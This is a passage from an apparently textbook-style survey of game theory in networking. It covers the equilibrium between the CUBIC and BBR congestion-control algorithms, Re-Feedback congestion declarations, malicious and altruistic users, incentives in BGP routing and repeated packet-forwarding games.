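where u(s) is its expected utility, the sum covers all available strategies, and λ measures how precisely people choose. The expected utilities must take the other players' mistakes into account. At λ = 0 everyone chooses blindly, and as λ grows the outcome approaches a Nash equilibrium.

In the forwarding game from the beginning, a device with λ = 5 drops the other device's packet 62% of the time if relaying it lowers its own payoff by 0.1, and 92% of the time if relaying lowers it by 0.5. The Nash prediction is 100% in both cases.

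Laboratory data support the idea that the cost of a mistake matters. Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (2001), had people play matching pennies once. One player won 80 cents if the two choices matched and 40 if they did not, and the other player had the opposite payoffs. About half of the players chose each side, as Nash equilibrium predicts. Goeree and Holt then raised the first player's prize for matching on one side from 80 to 320 cents. In the Nash equilibrium, the first player should still choose each side half the time, because that keeps the second player indifferent between the two sides. Instead, 96% of first players chose the side with the large prize.

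Quantal response equilibrium correctly predicts that they would favour that side, but not by how much. If both players have the same λ and care only about expected money, no value of λ takes the proportion above about 85%. A more flexible model could fit the data, but Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok showed that if the modeller may choose any distribution of errors, quantal response equilibrium can match any behaviour in any game. It then has the same weakness as an unlimited ε. The version with a single λ avoids this, especially if λ comes from other data.

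That version also gives a clear prediction for TCP. Suppose 100 senders each choose between an α of 1 and an α of 2, and measure utility in units of an equal share, c/100. With λ = 1, about 65% choose the aggressive setting, and with λ = 5, about 93% do. The figure is never below half for any λ, because the aggressive setting is always better and senders choose better strategies more often. An ε-equilibrium allows every sender to make the same mistake, but random mistakes would not all go in the same direction. If nearly all senders keep the standard settings, the more likely reason is that their software determines the settings.

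## A forecast of which congestion control websites will choose

In the older TCP game, selfish senders push their settings to extremes, which real senders have not done. A newer game gives websites a more realistic choice between two ready-made algorithms, and researchers can compare its forecast with data. CUBIC had earlier replaced NewReno, but *Are we heading towards a BBR-dominant Internet?* (Mishra, Tiu and Leong, 2022) predicts that BBR, which Google introduced in 2016, will not replace CUBIC in turn, because BBR's advantage shrinks as more websites adopt it.

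### How CUBIC and BBR set their rates

When a loss cuts CUBIC's window from W segments to 0.7W, the window t seconds later is

W + 0.4(t − K)³, with K = ∛(0.75W).

K is the number of seconds the window takes to return to W. After a loss, a sender with a window of 100 segments cuts it to 70 and is back at 100 in 4.2 seconds. Growth slows near the old maximum and speeds up again beyond it. Since only a loss stops this growth, CUBIC repeatedly fills the queue at the slowest link on its path.

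BBR uses the highest recent rate at which data arrived and the shortest recent round-trip time to estimate what the path can carry. Their product is the bandwidth-delay product (BDP), the amount of data that can be in transit without forming a queue. For a link of 100 megabits per second and a round trip of 40 milliseconds, the BDP is 500 kilobytes.

1. For one round trip, BBR sends 25% faster than its estimated rate, to find out whether more capacity is available.
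2. For the next round trip it sends 25% more slowly, which drains any queue it has just caused.
3. It sends at the estimated rate for six round trips and then repeats the cycle.
4. If ten seconds pass without a new shortest round trip, it cuts its data in transit to four packets for about 0.2 seconds, so that the queue can empty, and measures again.

BBR also caps its data in transit at twice its estimated BDP. The original version largely ignores packet loss.

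This cap determines BBR's share when it competes with CUBIC. CUBIC slows down after each loss and BBR does not, so BBR gains capacity until it reaches the cap. CUBIC senders do not pause while BBR measures the round trip, so some of their packets stay in the queue. As a result, BBR overestimates the shortest round-trip time and sets the cap too high.

The cap does not depend on how many CUBIC connections share the link. Philip and colleagues describe tests in which one BBR connection took 40% of a link it shared with one CUBIC connection, and still took 40% when it shared the link with 16, where an equal share would have been 6%.

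### A formula for BBR's share

Mishra, Tiu and Leong turned this explanation into equations, which are simpler if we measure data in BDPs and time in round trips on an empty path. The link then carries one unit of data per unit of time. The router's buffer, the memory that holds the queue, has room for B units. Let s be the combined share of all BBR senders, and m the amount of CUBIC data in the queue when BBR measures the round trip.

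BBR's data in transit equals its rate times the actual round-trip time. At the cap, it also equals twice its rate times the estimated shortest round trip. The actual round trip is therefore twice the estimate. With a full queue the actual round trip is 1 + B, and the estimate is 1 + m, so

m = (B − 1)/2.

Just before a loss, the CUBIC senders together have (1 − s)(B + 1) in transit. If they all cut their windows to 70% at once, the remaining data consists of m in the queue and a further amount on the wire, which is CUBIC's share of the queue at that moment:

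0.7(1 − s)(B + 1) = m + m/(m + sB).

With B = 3, m is 1 and s is exactly 1/2, since both sides of the equation equal 1.4 at that value. The BBR senders together get half the link, whether there are two or twenty.

Mishra and colleagues criticize an earlier model, by Ranysha Ware and others (2019), for assuming that the buffer is always full. They make a similar approximation in their own derivation when they set the average queue equal to B.

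### Where switching stops paying

The players are websites, each with one long transfer over the same link. Each chooses CUBIC or BBR, and its utility is its throughput. Suppose ten websites share a link of 100 megabits per second with a buffer of 3 BDP. The formula gives the following speeds, in megabits per second.

| Websites using BBR | Each BBR website gets | Each CUBIC website gets |
|---|---|---|
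| 0 | – | 10 |
| 1 | 50 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 16.7 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 8.3 | 12.5 |
| 9 | 5.6 | 50 |
| 10 | 10 | – |

If ten websites all use CUBIC, the first to switch to BBR raises its speed from 10 to 50. Once five have switched, a website that changes in either direction sees its speed drop from 10 to 8.3, so an even split is a Nash equilibrium. If all ten use BBR, any one of them can raise its speed to 50 by going back to CUBIC.

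In general, the equilibrium is the mix where the average BBR speed falls to an equal share of the link. If that speed stays above an equal share in every mix, all websites end up using BBR.

*Conjecture* (Mishra, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) had already suggested that CUBIC and BBR have an equilibrium. When all the websites are interchangeable, some equilibrium exists whatever the speeds are. If they all start with CUBIC and switch to BBR one at a time for as long as the next one gains, they stop at a point where no website gains by switching either way. The forecast's substantive claim is therefore that the equilibrium is mixed, with some websites using CUBIC and others BBR.

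Larger buffers favour CUBIC, because CUBIC fills a buffer of any size, whereas BBR stops at its cap. The mix also depends on whether CUBIC senders all lose packets at the same moment. If they lose packets at different times, more of their data is in the queue when BBR measures delay, which raises BBR's cap. The equations give these equilibria for 50 websites:

| Buffer, in BDPs | BBR websites if CUBIC senders slow down together | BBR websites if they take turns |
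|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 37 |
| 3 | 25 | 33 |
| 5 | 20 | 30 |
| 10 | 17 | 27 |
| 50 | 15 | 25 |

At a buffer of exactly 1 BDP, the equations give BBR the whole link, and every website chooses it.

### Testing the equilibrium with 50 connections

Mishra and colleagues tested every possible mix of 50 connections, with ten two-minute trials of each. They used links of 50 and 100 megabits per second, round trips of 20, 40 and 80 milliseconds, and buffers from 0.5 to 50 BDP. They then looked for mixes in which no connection would have been faster with the other algorithm.

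The observed equilibria lay in the predicted range except at the largest buffers, where BBR does not always reach its cap and the model overestimates its share. Repeated trials often gave different but neighbouring equilibria, because switching algorithms makes little difference to speed near the equilibrium. The buffer size in BDPs determined the result, and link speed and round-trip time had no separate effect.

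In another test, 30 connections had round trips of 10, 30 or 50 milliseconds. Every buffer size again had at least one equilibrium, and the connections using CUBIC were always those with the shortest round trips. CUBIC regains speed faster on short paths, while BBR's cap is higher on long ones. With BBRv2, a less aggressive version from 2019, the equilibria generally had more connections using CUBIC.

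From these results Mishra and colleagues predicted that BBR would continue to spread but was unlikely to replace CUBIC completely in the near future, if websites choose mainly by throughput. The forecast relies on several simplifications:

- Transfers are long. The equations do not cover web pages or video that arrives in bursts.
- All connections have the same round-trip time. Mishra and colleagues consider this plausible because much traffic comes from nearby servers that hold copies of popular content.
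- The buffer holds at least 1 BDP and no more than about 100.
- The link is always busy, and CUBIC loses packets only when the buffer overflows.
- Speeds settle into a steady state.
- Throughput is all that websites care about.

Mishra and colleagues defend the last of these by pointing out that CUBIC and BBR connections wait in the same queue, so a website that switches hardly changes its own delay. In a test with ten connections, the queue became much shorter only when all ten used BBR. Each connection would then have had an equal share of the link and less delay, but according to the model, any one of them could have gained speed by returning to CUBIC.

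The model also describes a single link. A real website sends over many links with different buffers, so the model does not predict one percentage for the whole Internet.

### A BBR developer's objection

Neal Cardwell, who works on BBR at Google, replied to the paper on the project's mailing list, in a discussion named after it, *Are we heading towards a BBR-dominant Internet?* (Taht, 2022). He objected that the paper considers only long transfers in a steady state. He wrote that BBR is meant to cope with the losses that occur when other connections come and go, not to be faster than CUBIC in long, steady transfers.

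CUBIC needs time to recover from each loss. Cardwell estimates that a CUBIC connection with a fair share of 25 megabits per second and a round trip of 30 milliseconds cannot use its share if new arrivals cause losses more often than about every two seconds. At 10 gigabits per second and 100 milliseconds, the limit is about 40 seconds, which matches the formula for K. In *Path Quality Part 3*, from the network monitoring company ThousandEyes, Sanjta reports that CUBIC's throughput drops by more than 70% when 1% of packets are lost.

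Such losses could change the equilibrium. If they kept each CUBIC website in the ten-website example below 6 megabits per second and BBR websites shared the rest, a BBR website would always get at least 10 megabits per second. Every website would then gain by adopting BBR, however many others had done so. The mixed equilibrium requires BBR's advantage to come at the expense of CUBIC users, but an advantage in coping with loss would remain after those users switched.

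Mishra answered in 2023 that the fault lies partly in CUBIC's response, which is the same cut whether it loses one packet or many. Cardwell agreed and noted that BBRv2 does take the loss rate into account.

### Tests with other settings and newer versions

Srivastava, Fund and Panwar (2023) challenged the forecast with experiments in *Some of the Internet may be Heading Towards BBR Dominance*. They expect BBR to prevail in only some parts of the Internet. The equations of Mishra and colleagues also allow BBR to prevail where buffers are close to 1 BDP.

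Scherrer, Perrig and Schmid (2025), in *A Control-Theoretic Perspective on BBR/CUBIC Congestion-Control Competition*, questioned the steady state itself. They ran ten senders in every mix of the two algorithms over a link of 100 megabits per second with a buffer of 1.5 BDP. When up to half the senders used BBR, speeds kept rising and falling in a cycle that BBR's measurements cause:

1. BBR measures the round trip while CUBIC's window is large. The queue does not empty, and the estimate is too high, by 34% in one test.
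2. The inflated estimate raises BBR's cap for the next ten seconds. BBR speeds up, and CUBIC loses packets and shrinks.
3. At the next measurement the queue does empty, so BBR's estimate is correct and its cap falls.
4. CUBIC grows again until it is large enough to distort another measurement.

The equilibrium equations cannot represent this cycle because they treat m as a single number. In these tests, they predicted BBR's share less accurately than a simulation that tracked speeds over time. Scherrer and colleagues also derived conditions under which the cycle must occur and found that real networks often meet them.

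The cycle does not rule out an equilibrium between websites, which may care only about their average speed. The equilibria that Mishra and colleagues found in the laboratory came from measured two-minute averages, which include any ups and downs. A bigger problem for the forecast is that Scherrer and colleagues report that BBR senders consistently got more than a proportional share. If that is true of every mix, all ten websites would choose BBR, whereas the equations give eight BBR websites and two CUBIC websites for this buffer.

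*BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno* (Sarpkaya, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested the 2019 model by Ware and others and an earlier version of Scherrer's simulation on three versions of BBR. It did not test the adoption game, but some of its experiments are relevant to it because they had groups of BBR connections compete with a single CUBIC connection. If the single CUBIC connection gets more than an equal share, universal BBR cannot be an equilibrium, since any BBR user could gain by switching to CUBIC.

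| Version | BBR's share with a small buffer | BBR's share with a large buffer |
|---|---|---|
| BBRv1 | More than equal | Less than equal |
| BBRv2 | Less than equal | Less than equal |
| BBRv3 (2023) | About equal | Less than equal |

With large buffers, CUBIC therefore survives against all three versions, as the forecast requires. With small buffers, the result depends on the version.

Sarpkaya and colleagues also ranked the models differently. For BBRv1 against a single CUBIC or Reno connection, the 2019 model's typical error was 7% of the link, compared with 22% for the simulation. They ran the connections for 1,000 seconds instead of two minutes and suspect that their simulations were too short for speeds to settle. Neither model described BBRv3 well in large buffers. Citing a 2023 study by Srivastava and colleagues, they add that even small changes within one version of BBR can significantly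 alter its behaviour.

Tests of BBRv3 with small buffers disagree. *Promises and Potential of BBRv3*, by Zeynali, Weyulu and colleagues, found that BBRv3 left no room for CUBIC at a buffer of 1 BDP. Sarpkaya and colleagues did not see the same effect with a round trip of 30 milliseconds. They think it appeared in the other study because the round trip there was 100 milliseconds, which slows CUBIC's recovery.

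Ware, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Algorithm Interactions*, give an example in which a long round trip has the opposite effect. They ran three BBRv1 connections against one CUBIC connection, with a buffer of 1.5 BDP. On a link of 100 megabits per second with a round trip of 320 milliseconds, CUBIC kept roughly 45% of the speed it would have had alone. At 50 megabits per second and 20 milliseconds, it kept roughly 5%. An equal share would have been 25%. The buffer's size in BDPs determined the outcome in the tests by Mishra and colleagues, but it does not over this wider range of round trips. Ware and colleagues found that BBRv3 took much less speed from CUBIC overall than BBRv1 did, but not in every setting.

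### If the algorithms rarely compete

All these tests make the two algorithms compete for a full link. Brown and colleagues argue that such competition seldom determines a connection's speed, and they cite a study in which the application, the sending computer or the receiver limited more than 60% of traffic. If they are right, most websites would get the same throughput with either algorithm. Every mix of the two would then be an equilibrium, so the game could not predict which mix will emerge.

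Competition does matter for some services. Applications that shared a link with the file-sharing service Mega got as little as 16% of their fair share, according to Philip and colleagues. A website that rarely faces such competition may still prefer BBR because it tolerates packet loss, or keep CUBIC because it is the default.

### What websites have chosen

*The Great Internet TCP Congestion Control Census* (Mishra, 2020) found that in 2019 about 36% of the 20,000 most popular websites used CUBIC and about 22% used BBR. Among the top 250, BBR was slightly ahead, with 25.2% to CUBIC's 22.4%. The paper estimated that BBR carried more than 40% of the traffic users download, because some very large services used it. Researchers still quote this estimate, but it describes 2019. The census could not classify the algorithms of nearly a third of the 20,000 websites.

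In *Keeping an Eye on Congestion Control in the Wild with Nebby*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2024) repeated the census with a new tool between June and October 2023. CUBIC was still the most common algorithm. BBR's share of websites had fallen since 2019, and some websites had switched from BBR back to CUBIC. Most new adopters of BBR chose BBRv2, while most early adopters that had kept BBR still used the original version. About 6% of websites, including those of Apple and Hulu, used a family of undocumented algorithms that the game doesn't include.

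These figures agree with the forecast, since BBR had not displaced CUBIC and its share of websites was falling. But they support the game only weakly, because CUBIC would also have kept its lead if most websites never changed the default. The census does not show why some websites returned to CUBIC, and it counts websites rather than connections sharing a link, so nobody can compare its percentages with a predicted equilibrium.

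Some websites' choices also do not fit the game. The 2023 census found that websites often use BBR for video and CUBIC for fixed content such as images, but in the model each website has one algorithm and one kind of transfer. Google had moved all its sites to BBRv3 by 2025, according to Ware and colleagues. A company that develops its own algorithm has reasons to use it other than higher throughput on a crowded link.

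Developers can also change the payoffs. The latest specification, *BBR Congestion Control* (Cardwell, Swett and Beshay, 2026), includes the rate of packet loss in BBR's model of the path. Ware and colleagues report that the Internet's standards body will not standardize BBRv3 until it coexists better with CUBIC. If the developers succeeded completely, each connection would get an equal share of bandwidth in any mix of BBR and CUBIC, and a website could no longer gain throughput by choosing one over the other.

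## What users want, and who the players are

The forecast about CUBIC and BBR treats each website as a player that cares only about throughput. In practice, a website's speed also depends on the maker of its operating system and on its network provider, who may want other things. A designer therefore has to decide whose behaviour the rules should influence and work out what those people want.

### One game, several possible players

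The forwarding game treats each device and its owner as one player, who drops the other player's packet to avoid the relaying cost c. A different model could assume that manufacturers decide whether devices relay packets, through software that owners cannot change, and that each manufacturer wants its devices to do well on average.

Suppose devices meet at random and one manufacturer has made a share p of them. Each of its devices then meets another of the same make in a fraction p of encounters. If the manufacturer programs all its devices to forward packets, forwarding lowers each device's payoff by c per encounter, but having its own packets relayed raises that payoff by p on average. The devices' average payoff therefore changes by p − c, whatever the other manufacturers do. With c at 0.1, forwarding raises the average payoff only if the manufacturer has made more than 10% of all devices.

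| Who decides | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The owner of each device | All devices drop |
| 20 manufacturers with equal shares | All devices drop |
| Five manufacturers with equal shares | All devices forward |
| One provider that controls every device | All devices forward |

If devices could recognize others of the same make, manufacturers would program them to forward packets only for each other. If owners learned to replace the software, they would become the players again, and every device would drop other devices' packets.

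### Declaring congestion in advance

*Policing Congestion Response in an Internetwork using Re-feedback* (Briscoe, Jacquet and colleagues, 2005) proposes Re-Feedback as a way to hold senders responsible for the congestion they cause. It starts from the problem that a provider can restrain a sender most effectively where traffic enters the Internet, but congestion along the whole path is visible only where traffic leaves it.

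Routers can signal congestion by marking packets instead of discarding them, and the receiver can report the marks to the sender. Under Re-Feedback, the sender then declares the congestion it expects by flagging some of the packets it sends next. *Re-ECN* (Briscoe, Jacquet and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with two congested routers, where the first marks 1% of packets and the second marks 2%. An honest sender flags 3% of its packets. A provider between the two routers sees 3% of packets flagged and 1% marked, and concludes that 2% congestion lies ahead. When the packets leave the network, the flagged and marked percentages are equal.

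Three mechanisms are meant to keep the declarations honest:

- A shaper at the entrance slows senders down more, the more congestion they declare. This discourages overstatement.
- A dropper at the exit discards packets from senders whose marks persistently exceed their flags. This discourages understatement.
- Providers can charge one another for the declared congestion that still lies ahead. A provider that lets its customers cause congestion elsewhere then has to pay for it.

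*Re-feedback* (Briscoe, 2009) describes a scheme in which each customer has an allowance for flagged traffic. If a sender declares a congestion level z below the true level u, a dropper discards a fraction 1 − z/u of the unflagged packets. With an allowance of 30 kilobits per second and true congestion of 3%, a sender who truthfully flags 3% of its traffic can send up to 1 megabit per second.

| Declared congestion | Sending rate allowed | Rate delivered |
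|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.5 Mbps | 0.5 Mbps |
| 3% (honest) | 1 Mbps | 1 Mbps |
| 0.75% | 4 Mbps | About 1 Mbps |

The sender who understates congestion sends four times as much and loses about three quarters of it. In 2005 Briscoe and colleagues claimed that honesty would be the dominant strategy. Briscoe's later proof shows only that a sender gains nothing by lying, not that lying makes a sender worse off. He argues that even a slight extra delay or penalty would make honesty the better choice. He avoids harsher penalties because an attacker could trigger them by imitating an innocent sender.

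The version with an allowance also treats the customer, rather than the connection, as the player. Opening more TCP connections normally gets a person a larger share of a link, but it does not increase the allowance. At 1% congestion, someone who sends 50 gigabytes uses 500 megabytes of the allowance and someone who sends 1 gigabyte uses 10 megabytes, however many connections each has.

### Senders who do not need their data to arrive

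The incentives depend on senders wanting their data to get through. Bauer and colleagues objected in 2006 that not all senders do. An attacker who wants to overload part of the network can declare no congestion and send at full speed. The shaper then does not slow the traffic, and there is no declared congestion to charge for. The dropper eventually discards the packets, but only after they have crowded the links before it.

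A sender without malicious intent could do the same. Erasure coding adds redundant data so that a receiver can reconstruct a file even if many packets are missing. An application using it could stream a large file without declaring any congestion, accept heavy losses when the network is busy, and get its data through at quieter times.

Adding a second dropper near the entrance does not solve the problem, because the sender then has to declare only the congestion up to that dropper, and providers further along still cannot trust the declaration. More droppers make cheating harder, but there is always some stretch of the path where declarations may be false.

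Bauer and colleagues accept that Re-Feedback may still be useful, since aligning the interests of some users may be better than relying on everyone's cooperation. But they note that most users send or receive data only a small part of the time, and ask what governs their behaviour when they have no interest in the network's performance. They also warn that even ordinary users do not always value an improvement in a single measure such as throughput.

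Briscoe answers the case of erasure coding by proving that redundancy does not increase the amount of data delivered. Suppose a sender has 1,000 packets and flags 30 of them to match 3% congestion. If it adds 1,000 redundant packets without more flags, routers mark about 60 packets in total. There are now half as many flags as marks, so the dropper discards about half of the traffic, and roughly 1,000 packets arrive as before.

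This removes the sender's gain, but not the harm to others. The redundant packets still use capacity on every link before the dropper, and a sender who loses nothing by adding them has no reason to leave them out. The dropper also relies on moving averages, so Briscoe concedes that it removes the gain from cheating only over time.

To limit attacks, Briscoe proposes that overloaded routers discard unflagged packets first. An attacker would then have to flag packets to do any damage, which would soon use up the attacker's allowance. Briscoe estimates that an infected computer on a typical 100-megabit home connection could attack at 10 megabits per second for about a minute, and at 30 kilobits per second after that. Filling a 10-gigabit link would take about 100,000 such homes, compared with 100 if each could send at full speed. He assumes that the overloaded router discards unflagged packets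 first, which is optional in the design, and that the attackers' providers enforce allowances.

A subtler attacker could send just enough traffic to make routers mark packets without discarding any. Honest senders would then have to flag more packets and would use up their allowances faster. For this attack, Briscoe accepts the objection that providers located before the first dropper after the congestion cannot rely on the declarations. He suggests that providers examine samples of traffic, correct their bills for false declarations and remove the offending traffic. He describes this as an architectural direction rather than a finished mechanism. Briscoe and colleagues also acknowledge that discarding packets deters only senders who care whether their packets arrive. They add attackers to the two kinds of self-interested party in the 2005 paper, users and network operators.

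Infected computers also raise the question of who the player is. The attacker decides what the computer sends, but the traffic counts against its owner's allowance. Briscoe expects the provider to help remove the infection, because a customer whose allowance keeps running out may move to a competitor. The incentive therefore works only indirectly, through the owner and the provider.

Even a sender who wants throughput may send useless traffic to gain later. In a scenario that Briscoe attributes to Bauer and Faratin, a user who expects to need more capacity next year adds to congestion now, so that the provider expands the network mostly with other customers' money. In their simulation, this worked for heavy users at the expense of light ones. Briscoe objects that the model did not let other users reduce their demand or switch providers, and that the strategy requires good predictions of both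 demand and investment.

Re-Feedback remained a proposal. According to the 2014 document, it required receivers to support congestion marking, and too few did when the Internet's standards body took up the subject. The group working on it therefore looked for a similar capability with different trade-offs.

### Malicious users who know everything

A modeller can include attackers by giving them their own utility function. *Game Theoretic Modeling of Malicious Users in Collaborative Networks* (Theodorakopoulos and Baras, 2008) does this for a network whose users repeatedly decide whether to relay traffic. Each time, a user relays for all neighbours or for none. An ordinary user who relays loses E per neighbour and gains N for each neighbour who also relays. On a link between an ordinary and a malicious user, the malicious user's payoff is the negative of the ordinary user's.

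Ordinary users see only what their neighbours do, and assume that each neighbour will relay as often as in the past. Malicious users know the whole network, everyone's payoffs, and that ordinary users make this assumption.

Suppose an ordinary user has four neighbours, three of whom always relay while the fourth is malicious. Relaying lowers the user's payoff by 1 per neighbour, so the user continues only while the expected benefit is at least 4. If N, the benefit from each neighbour that relays, is 2, the three cooperative neighbours provide 6. The malicious one can then always refuse to relay, which cuts the user's payoff per round from 4 to 2. If N is 1.25, the three provide only 3.75, so the malicious neighbour must relay about 20% of the time to stop the user from giving up. The user's payoff then falls from 1 to about 0.

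The malicious user's payoff falls from 1 in the first case to 0.75 in the second. This illustrates the main conclusion of Theodorakopoulos and Baras, that malicious users can achieve less when the cost of relaying to ordinary users is higher relative to its benefit. Users who need more cooperation in return for their own are harder to exploit. It can also be a mistake to model malicious users as people who never cooperate, since in the second case they do more harm by cooperating occasionally.

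The conclusion depends on what malicious users are assumed to want. When an ordinary user gives up, a malicious neighbour's payoff is 0, because that payoff counts only the damage on the neighbour's own links. But the three cooperative neighbours lose a relay and might give up too, so an attacker who wanted to damage the whole network could prefer to drive the user away.

### How a few unusual users change the outcome

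Theodorakopoulos and Baras contrast their model with an earlier one, in which users decide whether to install antivirus software and malicious users falsely claim to have installed it. An attacker then infects a random unprotected user, and the virus spreads between unprotected neighbours.

Suppose nine users form a row, protective software costs 1 and an infection costs 1.5. In one equilibrium, only the middle user installs the software. The other eight form two groups of four, and the virus reaches each group with probability 1/2, so each unprotected user expects to lose 0.75. If the middle user would rather harm the others and only pretends to be protected, the virus infects the whole row, and the expected loss of each of the other eight doubles to 1.5.

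Fear of liars can also reduce the total cost. In the honest equilibrium, the nine users' total expected cost is 7, because each ignores the protection that installing the software would give their neighbours. If fear leads the third user in the row to install it as well, the total falls to 6.5, provided nobody is lying. Thomas Moscibroda, Stefan Schmid and Roger Wattenhofer, who introduced this model in 2006, similarly found that malicious users can improve the overall outcome if the others are very averse to risk.

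Altruistic users can make a large difference too. If 10% of the users in Pigou's network move from the crowded lower link to the upper one to help the rest, their own delay remains 1 and everyone else's falls from 1 to 0.9. The average delay falls to 0.91, more than a third of the way from 1 to the optimum of 0.75. If half of the users do this, the outcome is optimal.

*BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (2005), by Amitanand Aiyer, Lorenzo Alvisi and colleagues, introduced the Byzantine-altruistic-rational (BAR) model, which allows for three kinds of user at once. Byzantine users may do anything, out of malice or because their equipment is faulty. Altruistic users follow the protocol even when it leaves them worse off, and rational users follow it only if that is in their interest. The aim is a protocol that rational users want to follow and that still works if a limited number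 of users are Byzantine. Aiyer and colleagues used this approach to build a backup service in which users store one another's files.

The designer does not need to know what Byzantine users want, but does need a limit on their number, typically somewhat less than a third of the total. One attacker with many false identities could exceed that limit. The designer must still know the rational users' utility function.

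### Honest route announcements

Provider networks are companies with contracts, so a designer may find it easier to guess what they want. The usual assumption, named after Lixin Gao and Jennifer Rexford, is that they prefer routes that earn money. As Godfrey summarizes it, a provider network prefers routes through its customers, then routes through peers (networks with which it exchanges traffic as an equal), then routes through its own providers. It announces its customers' routes to everyone and all other routes only to its customers. The assumption also requires that no network be its own customer through a chain of others.

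Under these conditions, BGP always reaches stable routes. With arbitrary preferences, deciding whether an equilibrium exists is an NP-complete problem, for which nobody knows an efficient general method. The earlier example, in which networks A, B and C can keep changing routes forever, shows how the conditions help. If the destination is a customer of all three, A can prefer the route through C to its direct link only if C is also A's customer. By the same reasoning, B must be a customer of C, and A a customer of B. A would then indirectly be its own customer, which the conditions forbid.

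Even if BGP settles on stable routes, a network may gain by announcing a false one. Suppose M can reach the destination only through N and wants N to use its direct link. N prefers to go through X when X uses its own direct link. X does so unless M has a direct link, in which case X prefers to go through M. If every network is honest, X uses its direct link, N goes through X, and M's traffic takes the longer route through both. But if M falsely tells X that it has a direct link, X switches to M. N then loses its preferred route and uses its direct link, as M wanted.

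Hagay Levin, Michael Schapira and Aviv Zohar showed in *Interdomain Routing and Games* (2008) that two conditions together rule out such gains. The networks' preferences must not form a circle like the one that traps A, B and C. There must also be a way to verify that a network received the route it announces, which would expose M's lie because the destination never offered M a route. Following BGP is then an ex post equilibrium without the payments that VCG requires, and even a group of networks cannot gain by deviating together.

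The theorem assumes that networks care only about the route their own traffic takes. In *Rationality and Traffic Attraction* (2008), Sharon Goldberg and colleagues considered networks that also want to attract traffic, for example because customers pay them to carry it. Verification is not enough for such networks. Suppose network M can reach the destination through A, which is worth 3 to M, or through B, which is worth 1. A customer will pay M 4, but only for a route that avoids A.

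| Route M announces | Route M uses | Value of the route | Payment from the customer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through A | Through A | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Through B | Through B | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Through B | Through A | 3 | 4 | 7 |

M does best by announcing one route and using the other. Verification does not prevent this, because B really offered the route that M announces. If M cared only about its own route, lying would gain it nothing, because it would get 3 either way.

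Goldberg and colleagues found that verification is enough if routing policies are restricted further, but they considered these further restrictions quite unrealistic. One possible restriction is that networks rank routes only by the neighbour that offers them. The customer would then have to ignore whether its traffic goes through A or B.

### How well the assumed preferences fit

*Investigating Interdomain Routing Policies in the Wild* (Ruwaifa Anwar and colleagues, 2015) compares the Gao-Rexford preferences with actual routes, measured from thousands of locations in consumer networks around the world. Existing models failed to explain 14% to 35% of routing decisions.

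Some apparent exceptions are errors of inference, because contracts between networks are usually secret and researchers have to infer who is whose customer. Anwar and colleagues traced some to misclassified undersea cables. Others had real causes, such as geographic constraints and networks that announce some of their addresses to only some neighbours. The figure of up to 35% is therefore not a measure of how many networks have different preferences. Routing can still be stable when there are exceptions, since the Gao-Rexford conditions are sufficient but not necessary for BGP to settle down.

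More recent work suggests that the fit has worsened. In *20 Years of Inferring Inter-domain Routing Policies*, Savvas Kastanakis and colleagues (2023) repeated a 2003 study and found that business relationships influence route choice less than they used to, and that networks sometimes give the same priority to neighbours with which they have different relationships. Selective announcements, which let a network steer its incoming traffic, had persisted over the two decades. Networks evidently do care how traffic reaches them, a preference that the theorem by Levin and colleagues leaves out.

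## Repeated play, reciprocity and free riding

Provider networks deal with the same neighbours for years, and two wireless devices in one building may need to forward each other's packets thousands of times. The one-shot forwarding game leaves out this repetition. Players who expect to meet again can make their future behaviour depend on what the others do now, which may give selfish devices a reason to forward packets. It may also let relays overcharge under a payment scheme that induces honest pricing in a single round.

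### The forwarding game with a future

Suppose the two devices play the forwarding game round after round. Relaying a packet still costs c, but a delivered packet is now worth b instead of 1. Each device gives the next round a weight of δ, between 0 and 1, relative to the current one, so a payoff of 1 two rounds from now counts as δ². The weight allows for impatience and for the chance that the devices will not meet again.

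Both devices forward until one of them drops a packet, and from then on both drop everything. As long as they cooperate, each gets b − c per round, which is worth

(b − c)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = (b − c)/(1 − δ).

A device that cheats gets b once and nothing afterwards. Forwarding is at least as good if (b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b, which simplifies to

δ ≥ c/b.

With b = 5 and c = 1, the threshold for δ is 0.2. At δ = 0.5, forwarding is worth 8 and cheating is worth 5. At δ = 0.1, forwarding is worth only 4.44 and cheating is still worth 5, so a device does better by cheating. The threat to stop forwarding is credible because once both devices drop everything, neither gains by forwarding alone.

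Reciprocity can sustain forwarding only if the devices do not know which round will be the last. If they did, both would drop packets in that round because they would have no future cooperation to lose. Nothing they did in the round before could change this, so they would drop packets then too, and so on back to the first round. Reciprocity also does not help a device at the network's edge that no one needs as a relay, because it cannot forward packets in return.

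### Lost packets that look like cheating

Radio packets sometimes get lost, and a sender may not be able to tell a lost packet from one that was deliberately dropped. Suppose 5% of relayed packets are lost, both devices can see which packets arrive, and δ is 0.99. A round in which both forward is worth 0.95 × 5 − 1 = 3.75 to each. Both packets arrive in about 90% of these rounds (0.95²), so permanent punishment ends cooperation after about ten rounds on average, even if neither device cheats.

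A more forgiving pair could drop everything for one round after a missing packet and then start again.

| Response to a missing packet | Value to each device | Does it deter cheating? |
|---|---|---|
| Drop for ever | 35 | Yes |
| Drop for one round | 342 | Yes |
| Ignore it | 375 | No |

Cheating once raises a device's payoff by 1. Under the one-round punishment, it also makes a lost round certain instead of possible, which lowers the device's payoff by about 3 on average. The one-round punishment is therefore enough to deter cheating, and it does far less damage than permanent punishment when a bad connection triggers it. Less patient devices may need a harsher punishment. At δ = 0.3, a single round is slightly too short to deter cheating, while permanent punishment still works.

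Tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy for repeated games, forwards in the first round and then copies the other device's previous move. It works poorly when packets are lost. After one loss, the devices take turns retaliating, and a second loss during this phase permanently stops all forwarding. With a 5% loss rate, forwarding stops after about 30 rounds on average. A generous version that sometimes forwards despite a missing packet can recover.

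### The folk theorem

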